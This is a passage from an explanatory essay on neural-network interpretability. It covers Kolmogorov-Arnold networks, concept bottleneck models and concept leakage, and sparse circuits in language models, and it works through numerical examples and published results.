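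A complete, ranked catalogue of curves is much more informative than a table of weights and could help a researcher decide where to look first, but it doesn't explain why the model prefers one next word to another. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the structure of KANs more interpretable but says nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated them at the scale of large language models.

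*KAN 2.0* acknowledges that even if every spline is interpretable on its own, the combined output becomes increasingly difficult to manage as the network grows, so a KAN "may only remain interpretable when the network scale is relatively small". It gives no limit on the number of curves, and a single number would probably be misleading because the arrangement of the curves also matters.

### Curves that take unnamed sums

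In Alice's pruned network, the middle node holds $\sin(\pi x)+y^2$, and the last curve is $e^t$. Suppose someone flips both first-layer curves, to $-\sin(\pi x)$ and $-y^2$, and changes the last curve to $e^{-t}$. The changes cancel, so the network gives the same output as before for every input, and the output still rises as $y$ moves away from zero. But a person who inspected only the curve for $y$ would see an upside-down parabola and might conclude that the output falls.

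The same is true of any shift or rescaling. If a node holds $h$, one can change the incoming curves so that it holds $ah+b$ instead, for any nonzero $a$, and replace the next curve $\psi(t)$ with $\psi((t-b)/a)$. A curve on a hidden node therefore has no fixed meaning on its own. Trained networks contain such mirror images. When Liu and colleagues used a weaker penalty on Alice's problem, two middle nodes remained that were almost identical except for a minus sign.

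The size of a curve can mislead a reader too. In the function $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2+(x_3^2+x_4^2)^2$, all four inputs are equally important, but in a KAN trained on it the curves for $x_3$ and $x_4$ were larger. A large curve has no effect if the later layers don't use its output. *KAN 2.0* therefore replaces the original work's size measure with a score computed backwards from the output, dividing each node's importance among its incoming curves. The new scores for the four inputs were equal, as they should be, but computing the score for any one curve requires the rest of the network.

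Even simple arithmetic can be hard to recognize. *KAN* describes a network that learned to multiply two numbers by using the identity

$$2xy=(x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2).$$

For 3 and 4, it computes 49 − 25 = 24, which is twice 12. A network in *KAN 2.0* learned a different method, based on $4xy=(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2$. A third method, for positive numbers, is to add their logarithms and take the exponential of the sum. Every curve in these networks is a line, a parabola, a logarithm or an exponential, and no single curve multiplies the two numbers. *KAN 2.0* calls the identity its network learned "far from obvious" and adds nodes that can multiply directly. With those nodes, the trained network uses only straight lines and one multiplication.

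Making a network smaller doesn't always make it easier to understand. In special relativity, two velocities $u$ and $v$, as fractions of the speed of light, combine to give $(u+v)/(1+uv)$. Liu and colleagues expected a KAN to need five layers for this, but pruning produced one with two. They realized afterwards that two layers are enough because

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv}=\tanh(\operatorname{artanh}u+\operatorname{artanh}v).$$

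Physicists call $\operatorname{artanh}u$ the rapidity and know that rapidities add. Someone who had never heard of rapidity would probably find the longer network easier to follow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that squeezing information into such a small space may make interpretation "subtle".

### Ten parabolas

A network can be hard to understand with very few curves, if it is deep enough. The following example is an illustration that nobody trained on data. It has one input, ten layers and one curve per layer, and every curve is the same parabola,

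$$f(x)=4x(1-x).$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the parabola rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has one rising piece and one falling piece. The second layer applies the parabola to this output, so its own output rises and falls once while the first layer's output is rising and again while it is falling, which makes four pieces. Each further layer doubles the number, and after ten layers the network's output has 1,024 rising or falling pieces.

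Anyone with a calculator can describe the parabola and apply it ten times, so the network passes Lipton's working test for simulatability. But the output is very hard to guess without doing the calculation. An input of 0.300 gives 0.043, and 0.301 gives 0.620.

There is, however, a simple description of the whole. Write the input as $x=\sin^2\theta$ for some angle $\theta$. Then

$$4x(1-x)=4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta=\sin^2(2\theta),$$

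so every layer just doubles the angle. After $n$ layers the output is

$$\sin^2\!\left(2^n\arcsin\sqrt{x}\right).$$

With ten layers, the output is the square of the sine of 1,024 times the input's angle. This formula also explains why the output goes up and down 512 times, and where each peak is. The network is understandable again, but only because someone thought of using the angle, which appears in none of its layers.

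It was also lucky that such a description exists. Suppose a person replaces each of the ten identical parabolas with $3.96x(1-x)$, which is only one percent lower and looks the same on a plot. Mathematicians know no comparably simple formula for the resulting network. Its output can also differ greatly from the original's, even though each replacement curve has an $R^2$ of 0.9994 (1 is a perfect fit) for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. For an input of 0.4, the original network gives 0.30 and the copy gives 0.88.

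### Testing the formulas

The copy shows why it is risky to judge a symbolic replacement one curve at a time. *An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter* (2025) reports that symbolic functions matched all the active nodes of its network with an $R^2$ above 0.99. That is good evidence for the whole formula in a shallow network, where small errors have little chance to grow, but it could be almost no evidence in a deep one.

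*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) deals with this by putting each candidate function into the network, training the network briefly and measuring the error at its final output. The method then fixes the chosen functions in place, a few at a time.

Another difficulty is that standard methods match each curve to one function from a list, which excludes combinations such as a sine plus a square. *PH-Symb* (2026), which models physical systems, points out this limitation and instead fits short sums of functions to the curves during training. Developers also have to decide how strongly to favor simple functions. *KAN-SR* (2025) assigns each function a complexity penalty, with values that its developers chose arbitrarily and tuned during their experiments.

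The best-fitting function can also be the wrong one. In a test on the motion of a relativistic particle, the correct function for one curve was $x^{-1/2}$, but *KAN 2.0* reports that $x^{1/2}$ fitted the spline slightly better. Near zero, $x^{-1/2}$ goes to infinity while $x^{1/2}$ goes to zero. A physicist would choose correctly because she knows that kinetic energy grows without limit as a particle approaches the speed of light, but someone who had only the curve would have no reason to choose $x^{-1/2}$.

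*KAN 2.0* also reports two attempts to learn a law for the stress in a stretched material. One network started from the familiar law for small stretches and ended with a readable four-term formula. The other started from random curves and found almost exactly the true law, with an error about a million times smaller. Both formulas describe what their networks compute, but only the second describes how the material behaves, and a reader couldn't have identified it by how easy it was to read.

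KANs have done badly on standard tests of formula discovery. Liu and colleagues report that their KAN came second to last on GEOBENCH, a benchmark of geometric expressions. They argue that this result understates the value of a network that people can work with interactively. An ordinary formula-finding program often returns nothing useful, and its user can't see why. With a KAN, she can look at the curves, set one to the function she thinks it represents, and see whether the error rises. If the true formula contains a function missing from the list of candidate functions, she can still see its shape.

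This is a good argument for KANs as research tools, and the curves can be useful even without a formula. *Are Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) Suitable for Imbalanced Data Classification?* (2025) gives an example from yeast biology, where the curve for one measurement rises through the middle of its range and then levels off. A biologist can compare this with what she knows about yeast proteins. In another dataset, a model's score showed that it had failed, and the curve for one feature showed why. The paper describes each curve as the model's complete transformation of a feature, which is true when each feature passes through one curve and the network only adds the results. If later layers transform the sum, the curve is only the first step, and the feature's effect depends on the values of the other features.

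*KAN 2.0* argues that people have defined interpretability too narrowly, as the ability to extract a formula. A chemist or biologist may only need to know which inputs matter or which work together. One of the paper's tools finds such groups by checking how the output responds to small changes in pairs of inputs. If the effect of $x_1$ never depends on $x_3$, the two can belong to separate terms of a sum. The tool recovered the right structure in simple cases, though the results can depend on the random start and on the thresholds a user sets. It worked on ordinary networks as well as KANs, because it examines the function as a whole and doesn't need readable curves.

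### Symbols from the start

In *Symbolic-KAN*, Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) concede that the complete formula of a deep KAN can be no easier to read than an ordinary network, even though each function in it is simple. They have the network select functions from a list during training, instead of training splines and looking for matching functions afterwards.

Each unit in their network starts with several candidate connections. A connection takes a weighted sum $s$ of the previous layer's outputs and applies a mixture of functions from the list, which includes powers, sines, exponentials and logarithms. During training, the mixture gradually sharpens until each connection has one function and each unit has one connection. Training can also switch off whole units. A unit that survives computes

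$$h=A\,f(\gamma s+\beta)+B,$$

where $f$ is the chosen function and $A$, $B$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. Faroughi and colleagues report that the method reliably recovers the right terms in regression problems and in equations of motion. They also use it to shortlist functions for other equation-finding methods.

The main advantage is that the trained model is already a formula, so nothing is lost in converting it to one later. With few units, the formula can be short enough to read. Even a short formula may be wrong about the system it describes when inputs fall outside the training range, and Faroughi and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem.

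The units are also less like the curves of a KAN than the name suggests. In the formula above, $s$ can mix every output of the previous layer, so each unit is an ordinary neuron whose function $f$ comes from a list. A reader has to interpret the weights in $s$ as well as $f$, and in later layers those weights apply to unnamed quantities.

Even with one chosen function per unit, a deep network can be hard to understand. The parabola $4x(1-x)$ equals $1-(2x-1)^2$, which is a single unit with squaring as its function. Ten of these units in a row make the network with 1,024 pieces. Every unit would have an exact symbolic form, but to understand the whole network, a person would still need to notice that each layer doubles an angle.

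## Does a layer of named concepts make a prediction understandable?

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, only the inputs have names, because every later value is an unnamed sum. A concept bottleneck model has named values in the middle of the network. For example, Koh and colleagues' bird model turns a photograph into 112 scores for attributes such as "black wings", then chooses among 200 species using only those scores.

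### From a photograph to a species

The image network that produces the concept scores is unreadable. If the model gives a photograph of a crow a high score for "black wings", a person can't tell whether the score came from the wings, the beak or a shadow on the branch.

For each named attribute, the network outputs a score called a logit, $\ell$, which can be any number. The formula $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50 percent and one of 2.2 means 90 percent. Koh and colleagues found that the most accurate version of the bottleneck model got 3.1 percent of the attributes wrong on new photographs, or three to four out of 112 in a typical photograph.

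The concept names can also be misleading. The human labels for individual photographs contained many mistakes, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. A crow facing the camera with its wings hidden still has the label, and the network can learn to predict the label from the beak. The score therefore estimates whether the bird belongs to a species that usually has black wings.

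The final layer only multiplies and adds. It computes a total for each species,

$$t_i=b_i+\sum_{j=1}^{112}w_{ij}\,\ell_j,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from attribute $j$ to species $i$ and $b_i$ is a constant. The species with the highest total is the answer. A person can look up any of the 22,400 weights, such as the one from "black wings" to "crow", multiply it by the score and see exactly how much that attribute added to the crow's total.

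But a high total for the crow doesn't explain the prediction without the totals for the other species. To find out why the model chose crow over raven, a person has to subtract the raven's weights from the crow's, which leaves another sum of 112 terms, and there are 198 more species to compare. Anyone can inspect this arithmetic, but it explains the prediction only if each concept's score contains the information in its name and nothing else.

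### How leakage works

Suppose two species both have black wings, and "black wings" is the only concept in a small model that has to tell them apart. The score, as a probability, is 0.8 for species A and 0.9 for species B. A person reads "present" both times and is right both times. The final layer computes

$$t=100\,(s-0.85),$$

where $s$ is the score, and the model answers B if $t$ is positive. This gives −5 for species A and +5 for species B. Treated as a logit, either value means more than 99 percent confidence in the right answer.

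Both birds have black wings, so the concept can't distinguish them. The image network has detected some other difference, perhaps in the beak, that affects the size of the score. This is called leakage, which means that a concept score contains information beyond the concept it is named after, and the model uses it to answer.

Training can reward leakage. Koh and colleagues got their best results with joint training, which fits the image network and the final layer together by minimizing

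$$\text{species loss}+\lambda\sum_j\text{loss for concept }j.$$

For the birds, $\lambda$ was 0.01. Each loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. For a bird of species A, a score of 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises the concept loss by 0.118, or 0.0012 after multiplying by $\lambda$. Without leakage, the model would have to guess between the two species, giving a species loss of 0.693. Leakage cuts that loss to 0.007, a reduction almost 600 times as large as the weighted increase in concept loss.

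Koh and colleagues also tried sequential training, in which the image network is trained only on the concepts and the final layer then learns from its scores. This doesn't reward the image network for leaking, but the final layer can still exploit accidental differences in the scores, for example if species B tends to perch in better light. In independent training, the final layer learns from the true concept labels, which are exactly 0 or 1, so it can't learn to use a difference between 0.8 and 0.9.

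The joint model misclassified 19.9 percent of the birds, compared with 24.3 percent for sequential training, 24.0 percent for independent training and 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. Leakage may explain part of the joint model's advantage over sequential and independent training. Better concepts may also contribute, since the joint model made slightly fewer concept errors (3.1 percent against 3.4). Comparing the scores with human labels can't show how much each contributed. In the black-wings example, every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100 percent.

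In a model with 112 concepts, small differences in the scores can add up to a large difference in the totals, even without a weight of 100 that might make a reader suspicious. If each score differs by only 0.02 between two species, and the two species' weights for each concept differ by 5, the totals can differ by as much as 112 × 0.02 × 5 = 11.2.

Leakage also makes correcting concepts by hand unreliable, because raising species A's score to 1 would change the answer to B. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that standard concept bottleneck models were highly accurate on one dataset but that corrections had little effect, which it attributes to severe leakage.

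### A bottleneck that lets other information through

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from how these models are defined. Training requires each score to contain all the information about its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information too. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire photograph and still meet the requirement.

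To measure leakage, they withheld facts that they knew about each image. In the Shapes3D dataset, for example, the model had to name the shape of an object, and they left the wall colour, the floor colour and the orientation off the list of concepts. They then trained one small network to guess a withheld fact $N$ from the true concepts $C$, and another to guess it from the true concepts and the model's scores $Z$. The ratio

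$$\frac{H(N\mid C)-H(N\mid C,Z)}{H(N)}$$

gives the share of the uncertainty about $N$ that the scores remove beyond what the concepts already do. $H(N)$ is the uncertainty about $N$ at the start, and the other two terms are the uncertainty that remains once someone knows $C$, or both $C$ and $Z$. If the scores held nothing beyond their concepts, the ratio would be zero.

Almudévar and colleagues also propose a remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, which penalizes any part of a score that the concept doesn't determine. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty is in essence

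$$\gamma\sum_j\,(z_j-3c_j)^2,$$

where $z_j$ is the score, $c_j$ is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Every photograph with black wings should then have a score of 3, whatever the species. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores during training. In the example with species A and B, the penalty would pull both scores to the same value, and a remaining difference of 0.1 would mostly disappear in the noise.

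The table below gives their results as percentages, using the strongest penalty for the minimal model. Leakage is the ratio above, averaged over the withheld facts that they treat as relevant to the task.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, standard CBM | Leakage, minimal CBM | Accuracy, standard CBM | Accuracy, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
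| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

For the birds, the standard concept bottleneck model kept as much withheld information as an ordinary network with no concepts (3.8 percent). This figure is low for both, probably because the listed attributes already predict most of the others. Standard models also kept information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, their scores removed 20.6 percent of the uncertainty about orientation.

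The penalty eliminated leakage on the simple objects but barely reduced it on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is hard to remove completely from more varied images. The penalty hardly affected concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3 to 95.8 percent on the bird attributes, but task accuracy on MPI3D fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent.

They write that this loss should not count against their method, and they are right if the aim is to understand predictions. Most of the standard model's accuracy on MPI3D depended on information that none of its concept names describe. Anyone who took the concept scores as the reasons for the model's predictions would have been wrong about most of them. The minimal model's low accuracy shows that the list of concepts was inadequate for the task, a problem that the standard model's accuracy had hidden.

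A simpler approach is to round each score to yes or no before the final layer, so that 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1. Havasi and colleagues proposed such models in 2022. Almudévar and colleagues tested a version that predicts the concepts one after another. Its accuracy was 24.2 percent on MPI3D and 75.5 percent on the birds, similar to the minimal model's.

In practice, nobody has a list of the withheld facts, so a developer can't calculate the ratio and use it to set $\gamma$. Almudévar and colleagues suggest other measures that need only the scores and the concept labels. Two of them tracked leakage fairly well on all five datasets.

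### Random concepts

Labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work, which limited early bottleneck models to a few datasets. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) automated the labelling. They asked the language model GPT-3 to list the important features of each class, then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to train one neuron for each feature. The number of concepts ranged from 128 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to 4,505 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72.0 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for an ordinary network.

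High accuracy with thousands of concepts is weak evidence that the concepts mean anything, as Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved. In many of these models, a frozen image network produces a list $z$ of $d$ numbers, and each concept score is a weighted sum of them. Srivastava and colleagues considered what happens if the weights for $k$ concepts are random. They proved that a final layer on top of the random scores can approximate any linear function $w^\top z+b$ with an average squared error of at most

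$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2$$

if $k$ is less than $d$, and with no error at all if $k$ is $d$ or more. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of $z$ in the direction in which it varies most.

A case with two numbers shows why. Suppose the image network outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a careless developer defines

$$s_1=z_1+2z_2,\qquad s_2=3z_1-z_2,$$

and names these scores "red beak" and "webbed feet". The original numbers are easy to recover, because $z_1=(s_1+2s_2)/7$ and $z_2=(3s_1-s_2)/7$. Any answer that a linear layer could compute from $z_1$ and $z_2$, it can also compute from the "red beak" and "webbed feet" scores, even though the names have nothing to do with the numbers.

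### Limiting the concepts per class

Random concepts work because the final layer can combine so many of them. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how many concepts the final layer may use. Their Number of Effective Concepts is

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\{w_{ij}\neq0\},$$

the average number of nonzero weights per class, where $C$ is the number of classes and $\mathbf 1$ counts 1 for each nonzero weight. The final layer of Koh and colleagues' bird model connects every attribute to every species, so its NEC is 112. A limit of five would leave 1,000 of the 22,400 weights. Srivastava and colleagues use five as their main limit so that a person can easily look at every concept behind a decision.

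They compared three concept layers at this limit. Their own model, VLG-CBM, takes candidate concepts from a language model and keeps only those that an object detector can find in the training images. The percentages below are accuracies with five concepts per class.

| Dataset | VLG-CBM | Label-free CBM | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6 | 84.1 | 67.6 |
| ImageNet | 73.2 | 60.3 | 41.5 |
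| Birds | 75.8 | 53.5 | 68.9 |

On ImageNet the limit works as Srivastava and colleagues intend, and random concepts do much worse than meaningful ones. On the birds, random concepts beat the label-free model by 15 points, probably because the image network in this test had already trained on the same bird dataset. Its internal numbers would therefore separate the species well, and the final layer could choose the five most useful of 512 random mixtures for each species. When Srivastava and colleagues used CLIP as the image network instead, random concepts reached only 25.4 percent on the birds.

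They also tested the common shortcut of letting a model use any number of concepts but showing people only the top five. On the bird data, they deleted all but the five largest weights for each species. This changed 49 percent of the label-free model's predictions, and 81 and 98 percent for two other concept bottleneck models, so the top five concepts in such a model often don't account for its answer.

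### Limiting the concepts per decision

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that NEC is too strict when there are few classes. With three classes and an NEC limit of five, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts. But a single class can include very different images, such as peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field, and may need many concepts even if each image needs only a few.

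Their Number of Contributing Concepts counts concepts separately for each image. The contribution of concept $k$ to class $r$ for image $i$ is the absolute value of the score times the weight,

$$u^{(i)}_{k,r}=\big|\ell^{(i)}_k\,w_{rk}\big|.$$

One puts the contributions in order, largest first, and counts how many it takes to reach a share $\tau$ of their sum. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.95, the first three are enough, because they add up to 9.6 out of 10. Averaging over all $N$ images and $C$ classes gives

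$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau=\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\min\Big\{\kappa:\ \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa}u^{(i)}_{(s),r}\ \ge\ \tau\sum_{k=1}^{K}u^{(i)}_{k,r}\Big\},$$

where $u^{(i)}_{(s),r}$ is the $s$-th largest contribution and $K$ is the number of concepts. With $\tau=1$, this is the same as NEC, as long as no score is exactly zero.

De Santis and colleagues also obtain their concepts differently, starting with an ordinary trained network. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a list of features, only a few of which are active for any image. GPT-4.1 names each feature based on images that activate it, then labels about a thousand images per concept to train the bottleneck. At an NCC of five, with $\tau=0.95$, their model reached 73.7 percent on the birds and 72.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 76.7 and 76.2 percent for the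 original networks.

The explanations can be very good. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the largest contributions were "black mask across eyes" (4.64), "gray body with white underparts" (1.75) and "white wingbars on gray wings" (1.60), reasons a birdwatcher might well give. But a short list of named concepts can also be a poor explanation. A variant of VLG-CBM recognized the shrike too, but its main reasons were the absence of red shoulders, of a stocky body and of a "large black spider".

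The limit applies to each decision, so the whole model can still be large. At an NCC of five, the ImageNet model still has 2,572 concepts with nonzero weights. A person can follow one prediction in a minute but learns little about how the model will classify the next photograph, which may involve a different handful of concepts. The count also leaves out up to 5 percent of the contributions to each class. If the contributions for crow and raven each total about 10 and differ by only 0.3, the omitted concepts could determine which bird the model predicts.

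### Concepts called "bird pizza"

To test whether the limits prevent leakage, De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept name with "bird" followed by a random word, as in "bird pizza". With these names, the original VLG-CBM came close to an ordinary network's accuracy on the birds while using one or two meaningless concepts per prediction (an NCC of about 1.5).

The cause was the labelling. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular species, and its object detector looks for the concept only in photographs of those species. If "bird pizza" is assigned to one species, only photographs of that species can get the label, so the neuron learns to recognize the species. Limiting the number of concepts doesn't help, because a single concept is enough to identify the species. De Santis and colleagues conclude that the original VLG-CBM is effectively a black box, which casts doubt on its score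 of 75.8 percent with five concepts.

They then had the detector look for every concept in every photograph, and accuracy fell substantially for both real and random names. Real concepts now did slightly better than random ones when NCC was tightly limited. In De Santis and colleagues' own model, real concepts had a clear advantage at an NCC of three to five but none at ten and above. They write that limiting NCC is not enough to eliminate leakage, because models with random words still do much better than chance.

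Automatic labels also make the names less trustworthy. When De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels for bird attributes with human ones, the two agreed 69 percent of the time, or 74 percent if GPT-4.1 saw one photograph at a time. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels, which were made by non-experts. But if a concept's training labels are often wrong, people who read its name will often misunderstand what its score measures.

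### Concepts that don't fit together

Besides leakage within a single score, the scores can relate to one another in ways a reader doesn't expect. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes the world is flat and describes every place by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both. The two distances then seem to contradict each other, because the traveller has no concept of depth.

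To detect such cases, Parisini and colleagues treat each concept as a direction in the space of a network's internal numbers and measure the similarity of two directions on a scale from −1 to 1. Let $Z_{rl}$ be the similarity of two known concepts $r$ and $l$, and let $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ be their similarities to an unnamed direction $j$ that a sparse autoencoder has found. The three are frustrated if

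$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl})\neq\operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}S_{lj}).$$

The two polar distances oppose each other, so $Z_{rl}$ is negative. Depth opposes both, so $S_{rj}S_{lj}$ is positive, and the signs disagree.

The similarity measure gives more weight to directions that strongly affect an ordinary network's answer when the network is uncertain. In 50 simulations of the traveller's world, the weighted measure showed significantly more frustration on a round Earth than on a flat one, while ordinary geometric similarity showed no significant difference.

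Parisini and colleagues also derived how much a hidden concept can reduce accuracy in a simplified setting, where all relationships are linear and all quantities follow bell curves. The best possible accuracy for a yes-or-no question, using only the known concepts, is

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{\frac{A}{B}},$$

where $A$ is the strength of the signal in the known concepts and $B$ is the variation that they can't account for. A hidden concept that correlates with the known ones can strengthen or weaken the signal. Suppose there is one known concept, which affects the answer with a weight of 1, and a hidden concept that shifts this weight up or down by 0.5. Then $A$ is either $1.5^2$ or $0.5^2$. If $B$ is 1, the best possible accuracy is 81 percent in the favourable case and 65 percent in the unfavourable one.

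The same pattern appeared across 600 simulated datasets. Concept bottleneck models were less accurate when the hidden concepts worked against the known ones (frustration) than when they reinforced them, while ordinary networks did about equally well in both cases. Frustration also distorted the correlations among the predicted concepts, so a reader who knew how the concepts relate in the real world would have misjudged how they relate in the model.

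The evidence from real data is weaker. Parisini and colleagues trained models to detect sarcasm in news headlines from positive and negative sentiment, and to tell gulls from terns by their white upperparts and gull-like shape. In each task they then added a third concept they knew to be frustrating, such as the intensity of the sentiment. Frustration between the original two concepts fell in both tasks, but the p-value was 0.0488 each time, barely below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it came from ten overlapping training sets. The researchers also chose the missing concept themselves, so the tests don't show that the method can help someone who doesn't know what is missing.

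### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Developers have begun to build language models with concept layers. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) presents some models that classify text and others that generate it. An earlier text classifier needed several GPT-4 queries for each text, which restricted it to samples of 250 texts. The newer models can handle datasets of more than 500,000. The paper claims that their explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe the computation the model performs.

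*Concept Layers* (2025) points out that these models depend on another language model to generate their concepts, are specific to one task, and have the bottleneck in the last layer. An ordinary transformer therefore does all the processing from the text to the concept scores, just as a deep image network produces the scores in the bird model. An exact account of the final layer can still leave that processing unexplained.

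The company Guide Labs makes much broader claims for a general-purpose model with eight billion parameters that it trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the model as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the input context, to concepts a person can understand and to its training data. The company's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* says the model's concept module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

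That wording may be too strong. Guide Labs' documentation for the model's software also lists "epsilon", a small correction term that makes the reconstruction of the model's internal numbers more accurate. Such a correction has no concept name, so if it feeds into the output, part of every prediction bypasses the named concepts. How much this matters depends on how often the correction changes the next token.

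The concepts are far too numerous for anyone to keep in mind. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the company never explicitly trained the model to learn. They include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. People have to name these concepts after training, and De Santis and colleagues caution that such a name is only a hypothesis about what the feature does.

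A post on the forum GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model's features to match labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. Guide Labs says users can suppress or amplify individual concepts, which would be good evidence that the scores affect the output. But a score can affect the output because of something other than its named concept, as the "black wings" score does in the example with species A and B. To answer the objection fully, Guide Labs would have to show that the scores contain little beyond their named concepts, for instance with a test like Almudévar and colleagues'.

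Guide Labs reports in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (June 2026) that capability and interpretability improved together in models whose training compute spanned three orders of magnitude. As one sign of this, the company says that larger models learn more disentangled representations, in which different concepts are easier to separate. This would make the individual concepts more readable, but a person would still have to combine a great many of them, because a language model makes a new prediction for every token. Even if five concepts were enough to explain each prediction, a 400-token answer would come with 2,000 contributions. A reader who worked through them could learn which concepts favoured each word, but not how the transformer arrived at those concepts from the text.

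## Do small sparse circuits explain what a language model computes?

A concept layer near the end of a language model doesn't explain the transformer before it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the transformer itself readable by removing almost all of its connections. They released the work in November 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. A researcher who repeated the work on other tasks then found that the small circuits in such a network can compute the right answers differently from the full network.

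### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues start training with all the network's weights, then steadily reduce how many can be nonzero over the first half of training, until only about one in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. Training still computes an update for every weight, including those at zero, so a missing connection can return if its update makes it one of the largest. Most of the networks have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and process up to 256 tokens at a time. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code written by OpenAI's GPT-4 models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

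In each of the twenty tasks, the network has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python code adds to a set with ".add" and to a string with "+=". In a third, it has to judge from a file's name whether a program should open the file for reading or for writing.

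To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues attach a switch $m_i$ to every node. A node with the value $x_i$ then passes on

$$m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\,\mu_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the node's average over the training text, so a switch of 0 mean-ablates the node. A program sets the switches by minimizing

$$\text{task loss}+c\sum_i m_i,$$

where $c$ is the price of keeping a node. Gao and colleagues usually aim for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token. They also let the program rescale and shift the circuit's final scores, because pruned networks are often over- or underconfident.

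With this method, circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than circuits in an ordinary (dense) network that predicted code equally well. The circuits are also necessary for the tasks. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes, the network did the tasks very badly.

However, the program's objective favors circuits that have few nodes and give the right answers. Neither term compares the circuit with the full network, so the program may choose nodes that the full network doesn't rely on, or nodes that work differently in the circuit than in the full network.

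### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening mark. One, the "quote detector", is positive for both single and double marks. The other, the "quote type classifier", is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

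An attention head computes a weighted average of the values $v_j$ of earlier tokens,

$$\sum_j a_jv_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{qk_j}}{\sum_i e^{qk_i}},$$

where $q$ is the query and $k_j$ is the key of token $j$. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 tokens, $qk_j$ is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for the other 19, and only the opening mark has a nonzero value. The mark gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+19)$, or 89 percent. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.89 or −0.89, and the network can choose the closing mark from the sign.

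The query appears to be constant, so the explanation doesn't need to include what it depends on. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at one value across all the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the query's contribution, and the explanation misses the small remainder.

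They also looked at one node of this circuit across all the training text, not just on the task. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero everywhere else. They say they picked this node because its pattern was so clear.

### Counting brackets

Closing a list is harder because the network has to detect whether the list is inside another list. A flat list ends with one square bracket and a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues found that the network distinguishes the two cases by taking an average and comparing it with a threshold.

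An opening bracket activates three residual channels, and an attention head in layer 2 adds these together to form an "open bracket detector". The head's query is almost zero, so it gives every token the same weight and computes a plain average,

$$d=\frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}},$$

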